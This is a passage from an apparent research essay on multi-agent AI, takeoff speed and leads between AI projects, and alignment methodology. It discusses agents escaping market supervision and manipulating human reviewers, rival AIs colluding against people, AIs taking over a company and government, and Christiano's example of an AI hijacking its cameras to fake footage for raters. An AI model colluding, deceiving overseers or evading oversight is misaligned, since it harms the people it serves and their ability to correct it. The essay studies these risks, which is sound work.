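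They give the example of a financial report that four agents produce together and none could have written alone. One agent divides up the job, another searches for market news and company filings, a third extracts the figures from those documents, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trends. The first agent then combines the results.

Tomašev and colleagues expect such networks mainly for economic reasons. The most capable models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough, and developers build specialized models to meet that demand. Shared communication standards then let agents from different makers find and hire one another. If connecting agents stays expensive, the network will stay sparse and general ability will arrive later. If it becomes almost free, the network could grow in complexity faster than anyone can build safeguards for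 it.

One part of their case soon became dated. They noted that most models could not complete software tasks that take a skilled person more than about three hours. In May 2026 the evaluation group METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, put the limit for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A network adds less as single systems become more capable. Their cost argument still holds, because a cheaper specialist remains attractive even when one model could do everything.

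The philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo, who criticised the habit of talking about "the" first AGI, offer another reason to expect teams. They argue that diverse groups search more widely than a lone expert and are slower to settle on a wrong answer. Doctors disagreed for decades over whether excess acid or bacteria caused stomach ulcers. An influential study in the 1950s seemed to rule out bacteria, and research on them nearly stopped, but a few dissenters continued and eventually proved that bacteria were responsible. Singer and Garzino Demo think the same reasoning applies to AI, because it depends on the structure of hard problems, not on human psychology. But one company could own the whole team of AIs, so the argument supports many systems better than it supports many owners.

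Developers can test a single model before they release it, but nobody is responsible for testing a patchwork of agents that forms by itself. The patchwork might reach general ability gradually, or suddenly when someone introduces a better program for coordinating the agents. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can solve, and watching for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusual amounts of information.

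Their main proposal is to have agents trade with one another inside a controlled market. It has four layers of protection because they don't expect any one measure to be enough.

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Make safe behaviour pay | Restricted access to the outside world, fees for harm to others, automatic halts |
| Baseline agent safety | Set minimum standards for every agent | Resistance to attacks, reliable shutdown, alignment of the individual agent |
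| Monitoring and oversight | Catch dangers that nobody predicted | Trained human overseers, continual testing, detection of clusters |
| Regulation | Provide outside authority | Legal liability, insurance, taxes on dangerous concentrations of computing power |

Several of the market rules adapt ideas from finance and environmental policy. Every agent would carry an identity that cannot be forged and leads back to a legal owner. Before accepting a risky job, an agent would pay a deposit, which it would lose if an independent overseer found malice or negligence. An agent that filled a shared database with entries 95% identical to existing ones would pay a high fee, because near-duplicates make searching slower and less accurate for everyone else. If a group of agents suddenly began to monopolise computing power, automatic limits would slow the group down or cut it off.

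Tomašev and colleagues suggest that such a system could be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can observe transactions between agents more easily than one AGI's internal reasoning. This advantage exists only if agents do their business in the supervised market. They recognise that this is hard to ensure, because the market is useful only if agents can affect the outside world, and each way of doing so could also let them escape supervision. Human reviewers could receive more requests than they can read, or be manipulated by a skilled agent. Safety checks also cost money, so careless agents could undercut careful ones unless buyers paid extra for certified safety. The proposal therefore depends on an authority strong enough to make agents and their owners take part, and competition between countries would make such an authority harder to create.

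### Fixed rules and opponents who adapt

While the DeepMind proposal is a set of institutions, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, examine the mathematics that researchers use to describe an AI's situation. They identify three assumptions that researchers rarely state. Exogeneity means that the AI's actions don't affect the data it gets from the world. Stationarity means that the world after release resembles the world during training. Singleton framing means that the mathematical model has one decision-maker, which treats any other agents as objects to predict. This is unrelated to Bostrom's singleton, since a researcher can use singleton framing to study a shopping assistant with no power over the world.

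These assumptions come together in the Markov decision process, or MDP, the usual model of a sequence of choices. It has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world;
- A, the actions the agent can take;
- P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the next state is s′ if the agent takes action a in state s;
- R(s, a), the reward for doing so;
- γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

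A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)],

where t counts the steps and E means the average over everything that could happen. P and R stay the same whichever policy the agent adopts.

In a simple example, two ferry companies compete on the same crossing and have both charged $60 for years. Each day company A sells 120 − 2a + b tickets, where a is its own price and b is company B's, and B's sales follow the same rule with the prices swapped. Each company therefore sells 60 tickets and, ignoring costs, earns $3,600 a day. Company A now trains an AI on its past records. B charged $60 every day in those records, so the state is always "B charges $60", and under the transition rule it stays there whatever A does. The best policy is then to charge $45, which would sell 90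 tickets and earn $4,050 a day.

Company A starts using the AI, and Company B matches its price. Each company now sells 75 tickets at $45 and earns $3,375, which is less than before.

| A's price | Daily income that A's data predict | Daily income once B matches the price |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | $3,600 | $3,600 |
| $55 | $3,850 | $3,575 |
| $50 | $4,000 | $3,500 |
| $45 | $4,050 | $3,375 |

Each price cut improves the AI's score in training but lowers A's real income. Trivedi and colleagues call the difference between the two columns the train-test-deploy gap, which reaches $675 in the last row. They call a policy self-undermining when the change that most improves its training score worsens its real performance. They also sketch a proof that this happens whenever other agents' responses hurt the deployer enough to outweigh the direct gain.

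The more accurate model is a Markov game. It has several players, each with its own actions and its own reward, and the next state depends on what all of them do. Player i's expected total reward, Jᵢ(π₁, …, πₙ), depends on everyone's policy, so A no longer has a single best policy. Its best price is $45 if B stays at $60, but $40 if B charges $40. Theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of policies where no player can gain by changing only its own.

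A game can have several equilibria, and they can affect outsiders very differently. If both ferries charge $40, each earns $3,200 and neither can earn more by changing its price alone. But charging $60 can also be an equilibrium if each AI has learned to answer any price cut by dropping to $40 for good. A surprise cut to $45 then earns A an extra $450 on the first day and loses it $400 on every later day. Unless A gives little weight to future profits (γ below about 0.53), it should keep its price at $60, and so should B. Passengers then pay 50% more than they would in the $40 equilibrium, although nobody told the AIs to collude and each one is serving its owner well.

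Trivedi and colleagues cite experiments in which simple pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. In more recent experiments they cite, agents based on language models did the same or divided markets between them. They conclude that a system can match its specification perfectly and still make things worse once it interacts with other systems that adapt.

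With better data, the standard model could handle company A's problem as long as B's rule stays fixed. A's AI would know that B matches prices, the transition rule would include this, the problem would be an ordinary MDP, and the AI would keep the price close to $60. But if B's AI is learning too, its rule depends on A's policy, so A has to model B's model of A, then B's model of that, and so on. Any real program must stop somewhere and treat the rest as given. Trivedi and colleagues also point out that releasing a powerful AI creates situations for which no past data exist, and that people who know of a prediction may change their behaviour because of it.

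These are good reasons to expect errors, but they don't show how large the errors will be. A system that looked several moves ahead might do well enough. Trivedi and colleagues cite financial markets, where decades of better modelling have not made long-range forecasts reliable. They propose testing AI systems against counterparts that learn during the test, but admit that no existing method meets all their requirements. They also argue that people reject decisions they had no chance to contest, so a perfect forecaster would still lack the legitimacy that cooperation needs.

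The ferry example also shows when a theorist can safely use an MDP. If B were too slow or too weak to respond, A's original calculation would be right. An AI with a decisive strategic advantage would face opponents like that, so singleton framing is a reasonable simplification in the single-AI scenario. It is a much worse one where rivals of similar strength can respond to each move.

### Would many systems stay many, and would people be safer?

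A world with many powerful AIs may be a short stage before one of them dominates. Byrnes's argument about unused opportunities supports this, since the first AI to become much stronger than the rest could seize what the others had missed. The multiplicity thesis supports the opposite conclusion, but it assumes that creators want to sell copies and rivals can make them. An AI that could already suppress its rivals would have no reason to permit either. Critch and Krueger's argument is therefore strongest for the period before anyone has such an advantage. The length of that period depends on how large leads are relative to the speed of takeoff.

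Critch's work gives a reason to study a period with many systems, even if it is short. In his "flash economy" scenario, a company releases free bargaining software on day 1, and developers use it to build automated trading agents. By day 150 the agents have deals with almost every major company, and early in the second year three of them are covering the Earth with factories. Competition shapes every stage, and he suspects that such factories are more likely with several powerful agents than with one, because rivalry favours whichever agent produces fastest. Tomašev and colleagues don't treat many owners as a stable arrangement either, so their proposal includes limits on runaway growth and taxes on concentrated power.

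Rival AIs could ally against people instead of keeping one another in check. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that superintelligences could cooperate by reasoning about one another's code, which people can't do reliably, so twenty of them with different goals could reach an agreement that left humanity out. The agents that divide up the planet in Critch's flash economy make a bargain of this kind. The ferry companies' rival AIs also reach an arrangement at the passengers' expense, without exchanging a message.

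Tomašev and colleagues propose searching trading records for signs of collusion, such as circular payments or coordinated prices among supposedly independent agents, and confiscating the deposits of those involved. They would also hide the details of the monitoring from the agents. Such measures could help because, as Trivedi and colleagues explain, cooperation usually evolves when partners meet repeatedly, can identify one another, and can punish cheating. AI systems that act anonymously or through shell companies often escape these conditions, and registered identities and deposits would restore some of them. But the measures work only while people can still enforce a penalty, and they do little against a large alliance of systems more capable than the overseers. Tomašev and colleagues also note that copies of one model may coordinate unusually well because they share goals, which would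 help them conspire as much as it would help them do honest work.

The remaining objection is that many systems offer many points of failure. Trivedi and colleagues, citing Bostrom, raise the objection that a group of AIs can race, collude or reach deadlock, and that a single well-aligned system would be easier to guarantee. They reply that this compares a good single system with a bad group of systems. A single system would still have to deal with people, institutions and other software, and its designers would have prepared it as if none of these reacted. If its alignment were slightly wrong, nothing would catch the mistake. They add that societies already have tools for governing many actors, such as regulation and reputation.

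The effect of extra systems on safety depends on how their failures combine. Suppose that each of ten AIs has an independent 5% chance of a dangerous failure. If any one failure is enough for a catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe is about 40%, eight times the chance with one AI. If the other systems can contain a failure, so that catastrophe requires all ten to fail, the chance is about one in ten trillion. Both figures depend on the failures being independent. Ten products built on the same model could all fail for the same reason, which would bring the chance back towards 5% in both cases. The systems in Christiano's cascade, which behave well only while society works normally, would also fail together.

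## How fast progress would go and how far one project could get ahead

Whether one project could get far ahead of the others depends on how quickly AI improves once it does its own research, and on how large the project's lead is when that begins. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about both mostly by analogy. Since 2025, economists and AI researchers have tried to estimate both. Their data are poor, but their calculations show which facts matter most.

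### A model of software that improves itself

An AI company can build a better system by using more computing power or by improving its software, which includes the network's design, training method, training data and the tools around the finished model. More computing power requires chips, factories and electricity, but better software can run on chips the company already owns, so software could improve much more abruptly. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked what would happen if AI took over all the research at AI companies while hardware stayed the same. They call runaway progress under those conditions a software intelligence explosion.

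Training a system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has just trained an AI researcher can run many copies. Eth and Davidson estimate that the computers used to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies in 2025, and many millions within a few years. The first copies might be slow. If each needs thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do the work of a few thousand experts. But Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of AI software already doubles about every six months, so each copy would soon need less computing power. They think the AI researchers could cut the doubling time to roughly a month or two.

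What happens after that depends on a number called r, the returns to software research. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. If S is the quality of the software and E is all the effort so far, then S = E^r. Each new doubling of S therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. The workforce has also doubled in the meantime, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling therefore takes

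2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. With r = 1.2 this is about 0.89, so the doublings get faster. With r = 0.8 it is about 1.19, so they get slower. At exactly r = 1 they all take the same time.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same computer can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the pair needs three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress fizzles out. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, the pair needs a month and a half, and the doublings keep getting shorter. In theory, infinitely many of them fit into eight months.

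If the first doubling takes one month, the two values of r give these results:

| | r = 0.8 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 1.2 months | 0.9 months |
| Fifth doubling | 2 months | 0.6 months |
| Total time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | 25 months | 6 months |
| Long-run behaviour | Keeps slowing down | Infinite after about 9 months |

Software can improve only so much on a fixed set of chips, so r must eventually fall to zero. Eth and Davidson see no reason for that limit to lie just above the level of the first automated researchers. Humans are probably simply the first creatures on Earth intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent possible.

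The table also shows that software can improve a great deal even if progress fizzles. With r = 0.8, it still improves about a hundredfold in the first year, when AI can already do all the work of an AI company. So the single-AI scenario's claim about speed doesn't strictly require r above 1. A short burst would be enough if superintelligence is only a few doublings away, but r would have to be well above 1 if it is very far off.

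### Where the estimates of r come from

Researchers can estimate r today, while people still do most of the work, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson collected estimates, mostly from Epoch AI, for several kinds of software.

| Kind of software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a standard planning calculation) | 1.1 |
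| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error, measured by data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The estimate for algorithms in general shows how rough these calculations can be. The typical family of algorithms became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while US programming employment and the number of US computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an estimate of 4, which Eth and Davidson advise taking with "an especially large grain of salt". Even the better estimate for image recognition ranges from 0.8 to 2.4.

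Eth and Davidson then adjust the estimates by judgement. The estimates mostly measure how much less computation a fixed task needs, which leaves out later refinements to a trained model and abilities that earlier models lacked. Eth and Davidson think each omission could double r, so their best guess is 1 to 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical gains came while computing power was growing, whereas their scenario holds it fixed. The final range includes the threshold of 1, so the study can support either forecast.

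In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) say they think the underlying data are even weaker than this range implies. They estimated r for language models using the number of published papers to measure research effort. But language models depend on residual connections, an idea that came from image recognition, and a count of language papers misses the work behind it. Counting staff and computers at AI companies misses what those companies learn from universities. If university research grew more slowly than company research, total effort grew less than the company figures imply, and the true r is higher. For output, they had only an average rate of progress, so they had to assume that the rate was constant.

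They also doubt that the model still applies when the workforce grows enormously within a few years. Economists developed it for whole economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. Taken literally, it implies that enough researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes, although they would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. It also accounts for the number of researchers but not for how clever they are. Infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would discover very little, while one system of a new kind might discover a great deal, so the model could overestimate or underestimate progress.

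Similar doubts apply to later forecasts built on this model. In a discussion of Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a reader objected that half the inputs to one estimate were guesses by five employees of AI companies, and worried that people would mistake the formal presentation for evidence.

### Whether researchers without more computers would get stuck

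The largest disagreement is about computing power for experiments. A researcher with an idea for a better training method has to train a model to test it, and adding researchers doesn't help much if they are all waiting for the same machines.

Ho and Whitfill represent research effort as a combination of thinking, L, and computing power for experiments, K:

F = L^(1/3) × K^(2/3).

The exponents are based on spending. A company that spends sensibly puts about two thirds of its money into computers only if computers contribute about two thirds of the marginal value. With these exponents, eight times as many AI researchers with the same computers produce only twice the research effort. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1/3) times as long as the last, instead of 2^(1/r − 1) times as in the simpler model. If r = 1.2, each doubling takes 41% longer than the last, instead of 11% less time. Progress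 speeds up only if r is greater than 3.

Their own figures for OpenAI fall well short of that. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on computing power grew by a factor of about 3.7 a year and its staff by about 2.3, while training became about three times as efficient each year. Together these rates give an r of about 0.96. Ho and Whitfill conclude that allowing for limited computing power divides every estimate by three, which puts them all below 1. If research needs experiments in a fixed proportion to thinking, no value of r produces an explosion, because extra researchers contribute nothing once the computers are busy.

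Eth and Davidson's strong reply is that better software reduces the computing power experiments need. Once people can train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, everyone with a laptop can run experiments on models of that size. If each doubling of software quality halves the computing power a useful experiment needs, the same machines can run twice as many experiments, so K effectively doubles along with L and the original model applies again. AI researchers could also design experiments more carefully, stop them as soon as the result is clear, and work on improvements that need little computation, such as the tools around a model.

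Much depends on whether small experiments teach researchers what they need to know about large systems. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. But Gundlach and colleagues found that recent improvements in training help large models more than small ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme version of this finding, in which an AI's capability equals its training computation multiplied by the smaller of that computation and the quality of its algorithms. If computation stays at 100 units, raising algorithmic quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 200 has no effect.

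Cunningham and colleagues give another reason to doubt that past progress shows how fast algorithms would improve with a fixed supply of chips. Companies have expected larger machines every year, so they have had reason to look for algorithms that suit them. If the supply of chips were fixed, they would have reason to look for different algorithms. Economists have also tried to estimate directly how well extra researchers can replace extra computers, using changes in the price of each, but the results were inconclusive.

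Training time could also slow the loop, since the largest models take months to train. Eth and Davidson expect companies to use some of each improvement to shorten training. A 30-fold gain in efficiency could let them train a system with ten times as much effective computation in a third of the time. Training time would then delay an explosion more than prevent it, provided each round of training can be shorter than the last.

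### The loop in 2026

By 2026, AI systems were doing enough research work for economists to study the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Cunningham and colleagues avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people use it for anything from AI helping with research to AI doing all of it. They ask whether there is a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing.

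Their test measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. Historically, doubling the efficiency of algorithms has raised the score by about 4.5 points. If each point makes research about 15% more productive, a doubling of efficiency also roughly doubles research effort. If r is about 1, as they roughly estimate, the doubled effort produces the next doubling of efficiency in the same time as the last. A gain above 15% per point would therefore make progress accelerate without outside help.

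One estimate of the real productivity gain per point comes from comparing two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies didn't clearly show that AI sped up engineers. By 2026, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At the 15% rate, the gain would have been about ninefold.

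This suggests the loop was not yet sustaining itself. Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is probably too high, because people overestimate how much AI helps them and because staff time is only part of what research needs. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be increasing, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

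The 15% threshold is as uncertain as the 9%. It depends on how quickly algorithms improve, and Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates besides the threefold yearly gain they use. The other estimates give very different thresholds in the same formula:

| Estimated yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Gain per point needed for self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times (early training, small models) | 42% |
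| 2.5 times (early training, largest models) | 18% |
| 3 times (the estimate they use) | 15% |
| 10 times (all kinds of software improvement) | 7% |

With the last estimate, 9% would already be enough. That makes "not yet" a weak conclusion, though it doesn't show that an acceleration has begun, because a broader measure of progress may need a broader measure of effort too. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

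Other evidence from the companies shows that AI has become much more useful in research, but it shows less clearly that research itself is going faster. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a news article on Anthropic's figures, reports that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the first version of its coding tool. Its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But lines of code don't measure research results, and people may write longer programs when writing takes no effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite a more relevant comparison from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which looked at choices about what to do next in a research project. Claude Mythos Preview made a better choice than the human researcher 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025.

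OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduces another OpenAI chart showing the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. He guesses that the steep climb in late July came when employees got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. These figures measure what goes into research, and they would support a fast takeoff if discoveries had multiplied too. If spending rises a hundredfold while algorithms keep improving at the old rate, the returns are low and r is smaller than the earlier data implied.

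### Accelerations that stop

Progress could also speed up and then slow down again. Suppose training a model takes two steps, each using 50 units of computation, and AI is good at improving only one of them. A tenfold improvement in that step cuts the total from 100 units to 55, but the next tenfold improvement cuts it only to 50.5. Cunningham and colleagues expect spurts of this kind because AI will be better at some parts of the work than others. It does best at work that a program can check quickly, such as making existing code run faster, and has a harder time where a test takes months, as with a new network design.

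Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. AI might become very good at improving its own software, and at mathematics and programming generally, while remaining mediocre at work where success is hard to check. AI's improvement of its own algorithms could then accelerate without showing up in Christiano's output test. Whether such a system would stay narrow matters for the single-AI scenario. Cunningham and colleagues mention one way it might become broader. While searching for better benchmark scores, a narrow system could find a method of learning quickly from few examples, which would then improve all its other capabilities.

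Outside the laboratory, money and politics could slow the loop. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The economy may also not grow fast enough to pay for ever larger investments in research. Forecasts from August 2025 reflected such doubts. The median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective computing power would triple by 2029, and the median "superforecaster" (a person with an unusually good forecasting record) gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor without people would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible, because an AI can do all the research and still run into diminishing returns.

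### How speed turns a small lead into a large one

In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues describe a common belief they call the dominance doctrine. Its supporters expect that once AI automates AI research, even a small lead will compound until nobody can catch up, and that the leader will use it to gain military and economic supremacy. Unlike Yudkowsky, they expect the winning project to keep control of its AI.

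Faster progress alone can turn the same lead in time into a larger lead in ability. If a project is L months ahead of its rival and ability doubles every d months, the leader is 2^(L/d) times as capable. With a four-month lead and a doubling time of four months, the leader is twice as capable. If ability doubles every two weeks, the same lead contains almost nine doublings, and the leader is about 400 times as capable.

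This links two of the single-AI scenario's assumptions. In a fast takeoff, an ordinary head start is enough to produce a dominant project, but anyone who expects both gradual progress and a dominant project has to explain where an extraordinary head start would come from. The lead also depends on r. Suppose two projects have the same chips, share no ideas and follow the simple model, with a first doubling time of one month. The rival starts four months after the leader.

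| Months after the leader starts | Leader's advantage if r = 0.8 | Leader's advantage if r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 times | 31 times |
| 8 | 4 times | about 7,500 times |
| 12 | 3 times | model has broken down |
| 24 | 2 times | model has broken down |

If r is above 1, the gap grows faster and faster. If r is below 1, the gap is largest when the rival starts and then shrinks, because each doubling takes the leader longer than the last and a four-month lead amounts to less and less progress. The leader's best chance to act would then come early. A rival could also make up for a threefold difference in software by owning three times as many chips.

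The single-AI scenario requires more than a large lead in software efficiency. Software that is 400 times as efficient might let a company run 400 times as many AI researchers, but they would still need factories to build weapons and time to test them. A rival that stole a copy of the leader's system would close most of the gap in an afternoon. The calculation also assumes that projects progress independently.

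*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) extends a model of the research loop to several organisations that learn from one another. Shared improvements can make progress self-reinforcing across the whole field, even when no organisation could sustain an acceleration alone. This would be a fast takeoff with no runaway leader, as in Critch's flash economy. Keeping secrets would slow down everyone, including the leader.

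### Decisive advantage without a fast takeoff, and a mistake

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) made the best-known argument that one project could win even if takeoff is gradual. He was replying to people who thought continuous growth across many projects would always leave rivals close enough to band together against the leader. He defined a soft takeoff as something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast.

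He argued that for most of human history, a 30-year technological lead was probably not enough to conquer the world. During and after the Industrial Revolution it plausibly was, because technology changed so much in 30 years. If the lead a conqueror needs shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up, a soft takeoff would require a lead of only 0.3 to 3 years. Technology companies often have leads that long, and one that kept its lead for the few years of the takeoff could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

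No country conquered the world in the Industrial Revolution, and Kokotajlo attributed this to ideas leaking. Rivals had decades to copy from an entire economy, whereas a single AI company could keep its ideas secret for a few years. He also thought the leader might widen its lead by attracting talent and investment, or by lobbying for rules that slowed its competitors.

A few months later Kokotajlo found the mistake, which he says none of his commenters had noticed. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a field produces 10 important ideas a year and the leader has 30 that nobody else knows. The others would need three years to catch up. If progress becomes ten times as fast, the field produces 100 ideas a year, and the others can catch up in less than four months. Kokotajlo estimates that the leader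 needs to be about three years ahead even at that speed, so it would have to increase its stock of secret ideas from 30 to 300.

He compared the projects to two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. The lead calculation describes this case, in which each project makes all its own progress. If 90% of the leader's new ideas instead come from research that everyone can read, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance between them grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks greatly as they speed up. Kokotajlo concluded that a takeoff shared among many projects has "a strong automatic force" against a decisive advantage.

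The correction applies to AI the old point about why companies rarely get ahead of the rest of the world, and it makes the private share of progress central. Kokotajlo still thought that doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give one company a decisive advantage, though he gave no calculation for the figure.

Kokotajlo kept some of his other conclusions too. Christiano had agreed that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily. Kokotajlo pointed out that small groups often gain control of large ones, and he imagined a company taking over its government through lobbying, activism and some trickery, probably after its own AIs had taken over the company. A commenter suggested that spying and leaks might not speed up as much as research does, which would make secrets easier to keep than in earlier accelerations.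 Kokotajlo agreed but did not know whether this would offset his mistake. By then he thought the most plausible catastrophe was something like Christiano's cascade of failing AI systems.

### Observations that would change the odds

A slowdown in the supply of chips would be one of the most informative events. If software kept improving at the same rate with a flat supply, the objection about computing power would be much weaker. If software progress slowed as well, r would matter much less than the number of chips. Companies could learn something similar without a shortage. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover, and testing whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones.

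As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computers, or both. If doubling the staff alone brought nearly as much as doubling both, AI systems doing research could speed up the work a great deal. If it brought almost nothing, they would mostly be waiting for computers. Companies could also publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI labour, and what share of their technical advances AI produced. If controlled trials showed that each additional point on the capability index raised productivity by more than the last, that would be evidence for a fast takeoff. A hundredfold rise in AI labour with no change in the pace of discovery would be evidence for a gradual one.

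Evidence about leads has to include both time and ability. Suppose rivals now take four months to match the leader's best system. If they still take four months after progress has become several times as fast, the leader is pulling away in ability and the single-AI scenario becomes more plausible. If the delay shrinks as fast as the doubling time, shared ideas are keeping rivals close to the leader, as in Kokotajlo's example of the wind. Comparing the best closed models with the best downloadable ones helps show what outsiders can do without the leader's secrets, but it covers only released models. A company that used its strongest system for its own research and delayed the release could extend its lead while the public gap stayed the same.

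All these measurements concern language models and the companies that build them. If Byrnes is right that superintelligence will come from a different method, the figures could show steady, widely shared progress until shortly before one project took off.

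## Whether a solution for one AI would work for many

A researcher can think the single-AI scenario unlikely and still defend working on it. The main defence is the transfer claim, which holds that a solution for that scenario would also work in easier scenarios or scenarios with more AIs. The argument is that a lone superintelligence that people have one chance to align is the hardest case, and that a method that handles the hardest case will handle the others, so a theorist loses nothing by assuming it.

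A solution for the single-AI scenario may not work for many AIs, because the single-AI scenario is the hardest in only some respects. People would have the least time and no second try. But they would also have only one system to align, and a project that is years ahead could use a slow, expensive safety method because no rival would be close enough to exploit the delay.

Suppose method A cuts a system's chance of causing a disaster from 1% to 0.1% at great expense, while method B cuts it only to 0.3% but costs almost nothing. A single leading project would choose A. Now suppose ten companies run one system each, the systems fail independently, and any failure is a disaster for everyone. If competition leaves only five companies able to afford A and the others use nothing, the total risk is about 5.4%. If all ten use B, the total risk is about 3%, so B is the better method in this case even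 though A makes each system that uses it safer.

The second step can also fail if the solution to the hard case relies on something missing from the easier case. Suppose a theorist proves that an agent with a certain utility function will always accept correction. If people can write that function into a machine, the machine will accept correction however clever it becomes. But a company that trains a language model on ratings can't write the function into the model, so the theorem doesn't help with this much weaker system.

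### Christiano's worst-case method

Christiano defends a narrower version of the claim in *My research methodology* (2021). He wants to avoid what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most techniques for preventing this depend on facts nobody knows yet, such as what neural networks learn and how they change as they grow. He looks for a training method that would work whatever those facts turn out to be.

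Paul Christiano alternates between proposing a method and trying to tell a plausible story in which it produces an egregiously misaligned AI. One such story is enough for him to reject the method, even if he doesn't know how likely it is. He also rejects methods that are uncompetitive, meaning that an AI trained with them would be much less useful than its rivals.

Christiano's first example is an AI that predicts what its cameras will show after each possible plan. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI picks a plan whose video should get a high rating. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than the raters do. Some plans secretly gain control of the cameras and make them show false footage that can look better than any real outcome, so the AI picks one of those plans. He isn't sure that this would ever happen, but he knows of nothing that rules it out.

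He then considers giving the raters AI assistants that point out consequences they missed, and later a method that accepts only models of the world that people can understand. He describes a way each could fail. In the last failure story, the AI predicts everything by simulating atoms and never learns how the atoms relate to the things people care about. This story turned out to be inconsistent, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that contains it. A milder version, in which the AI uses concepts that are simpler than ours and alien to us, avoids this problem.

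Christiano put the chance of finding a method that no such story defeats at 25–50%. If he failed, he expected at least to identify simple situations in which misalignment seems inevitable. Critics objected that real networks won't work like the tidy models in his stories. He replied that if a technique fails on simple reasoning, he doubted it would work on complex reasoning. He didn't expect theory to be enough. He saw perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only experiments would matter, so he wanted people to work on theory and experiments at the same time.

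He also argued that a method found this way could work even if researchers don't know "what AI will look like or how quickly it will advance". His procedure supports this claim, since he has already tried to break the method under many assumptions about how AI learns and how quickly it advances. It gives much less reason to think the method would work for many AIs, because each story concerns one model and the people who train it.

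Other AIs come into Christiano's worst-case method in two ways. First, it requires an alignment method to be competitive, which matters only if there are rivals. Second, when every method seems doomed, Christiano may add assumptions about the world. His example is the strategy-stealing assumption, which is roughly that for any plan an unaligned AI could use to gain influence, people with aligned AIs could use one that works about as well. Under this assumption, people who start with most of the world's resources should keep most of the influence. But if the assumption is false, humanity could lose even if every person had a faithful AI. The worst-case method doesn't establish whether it is true.

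### Would an aligned company let its owners die?

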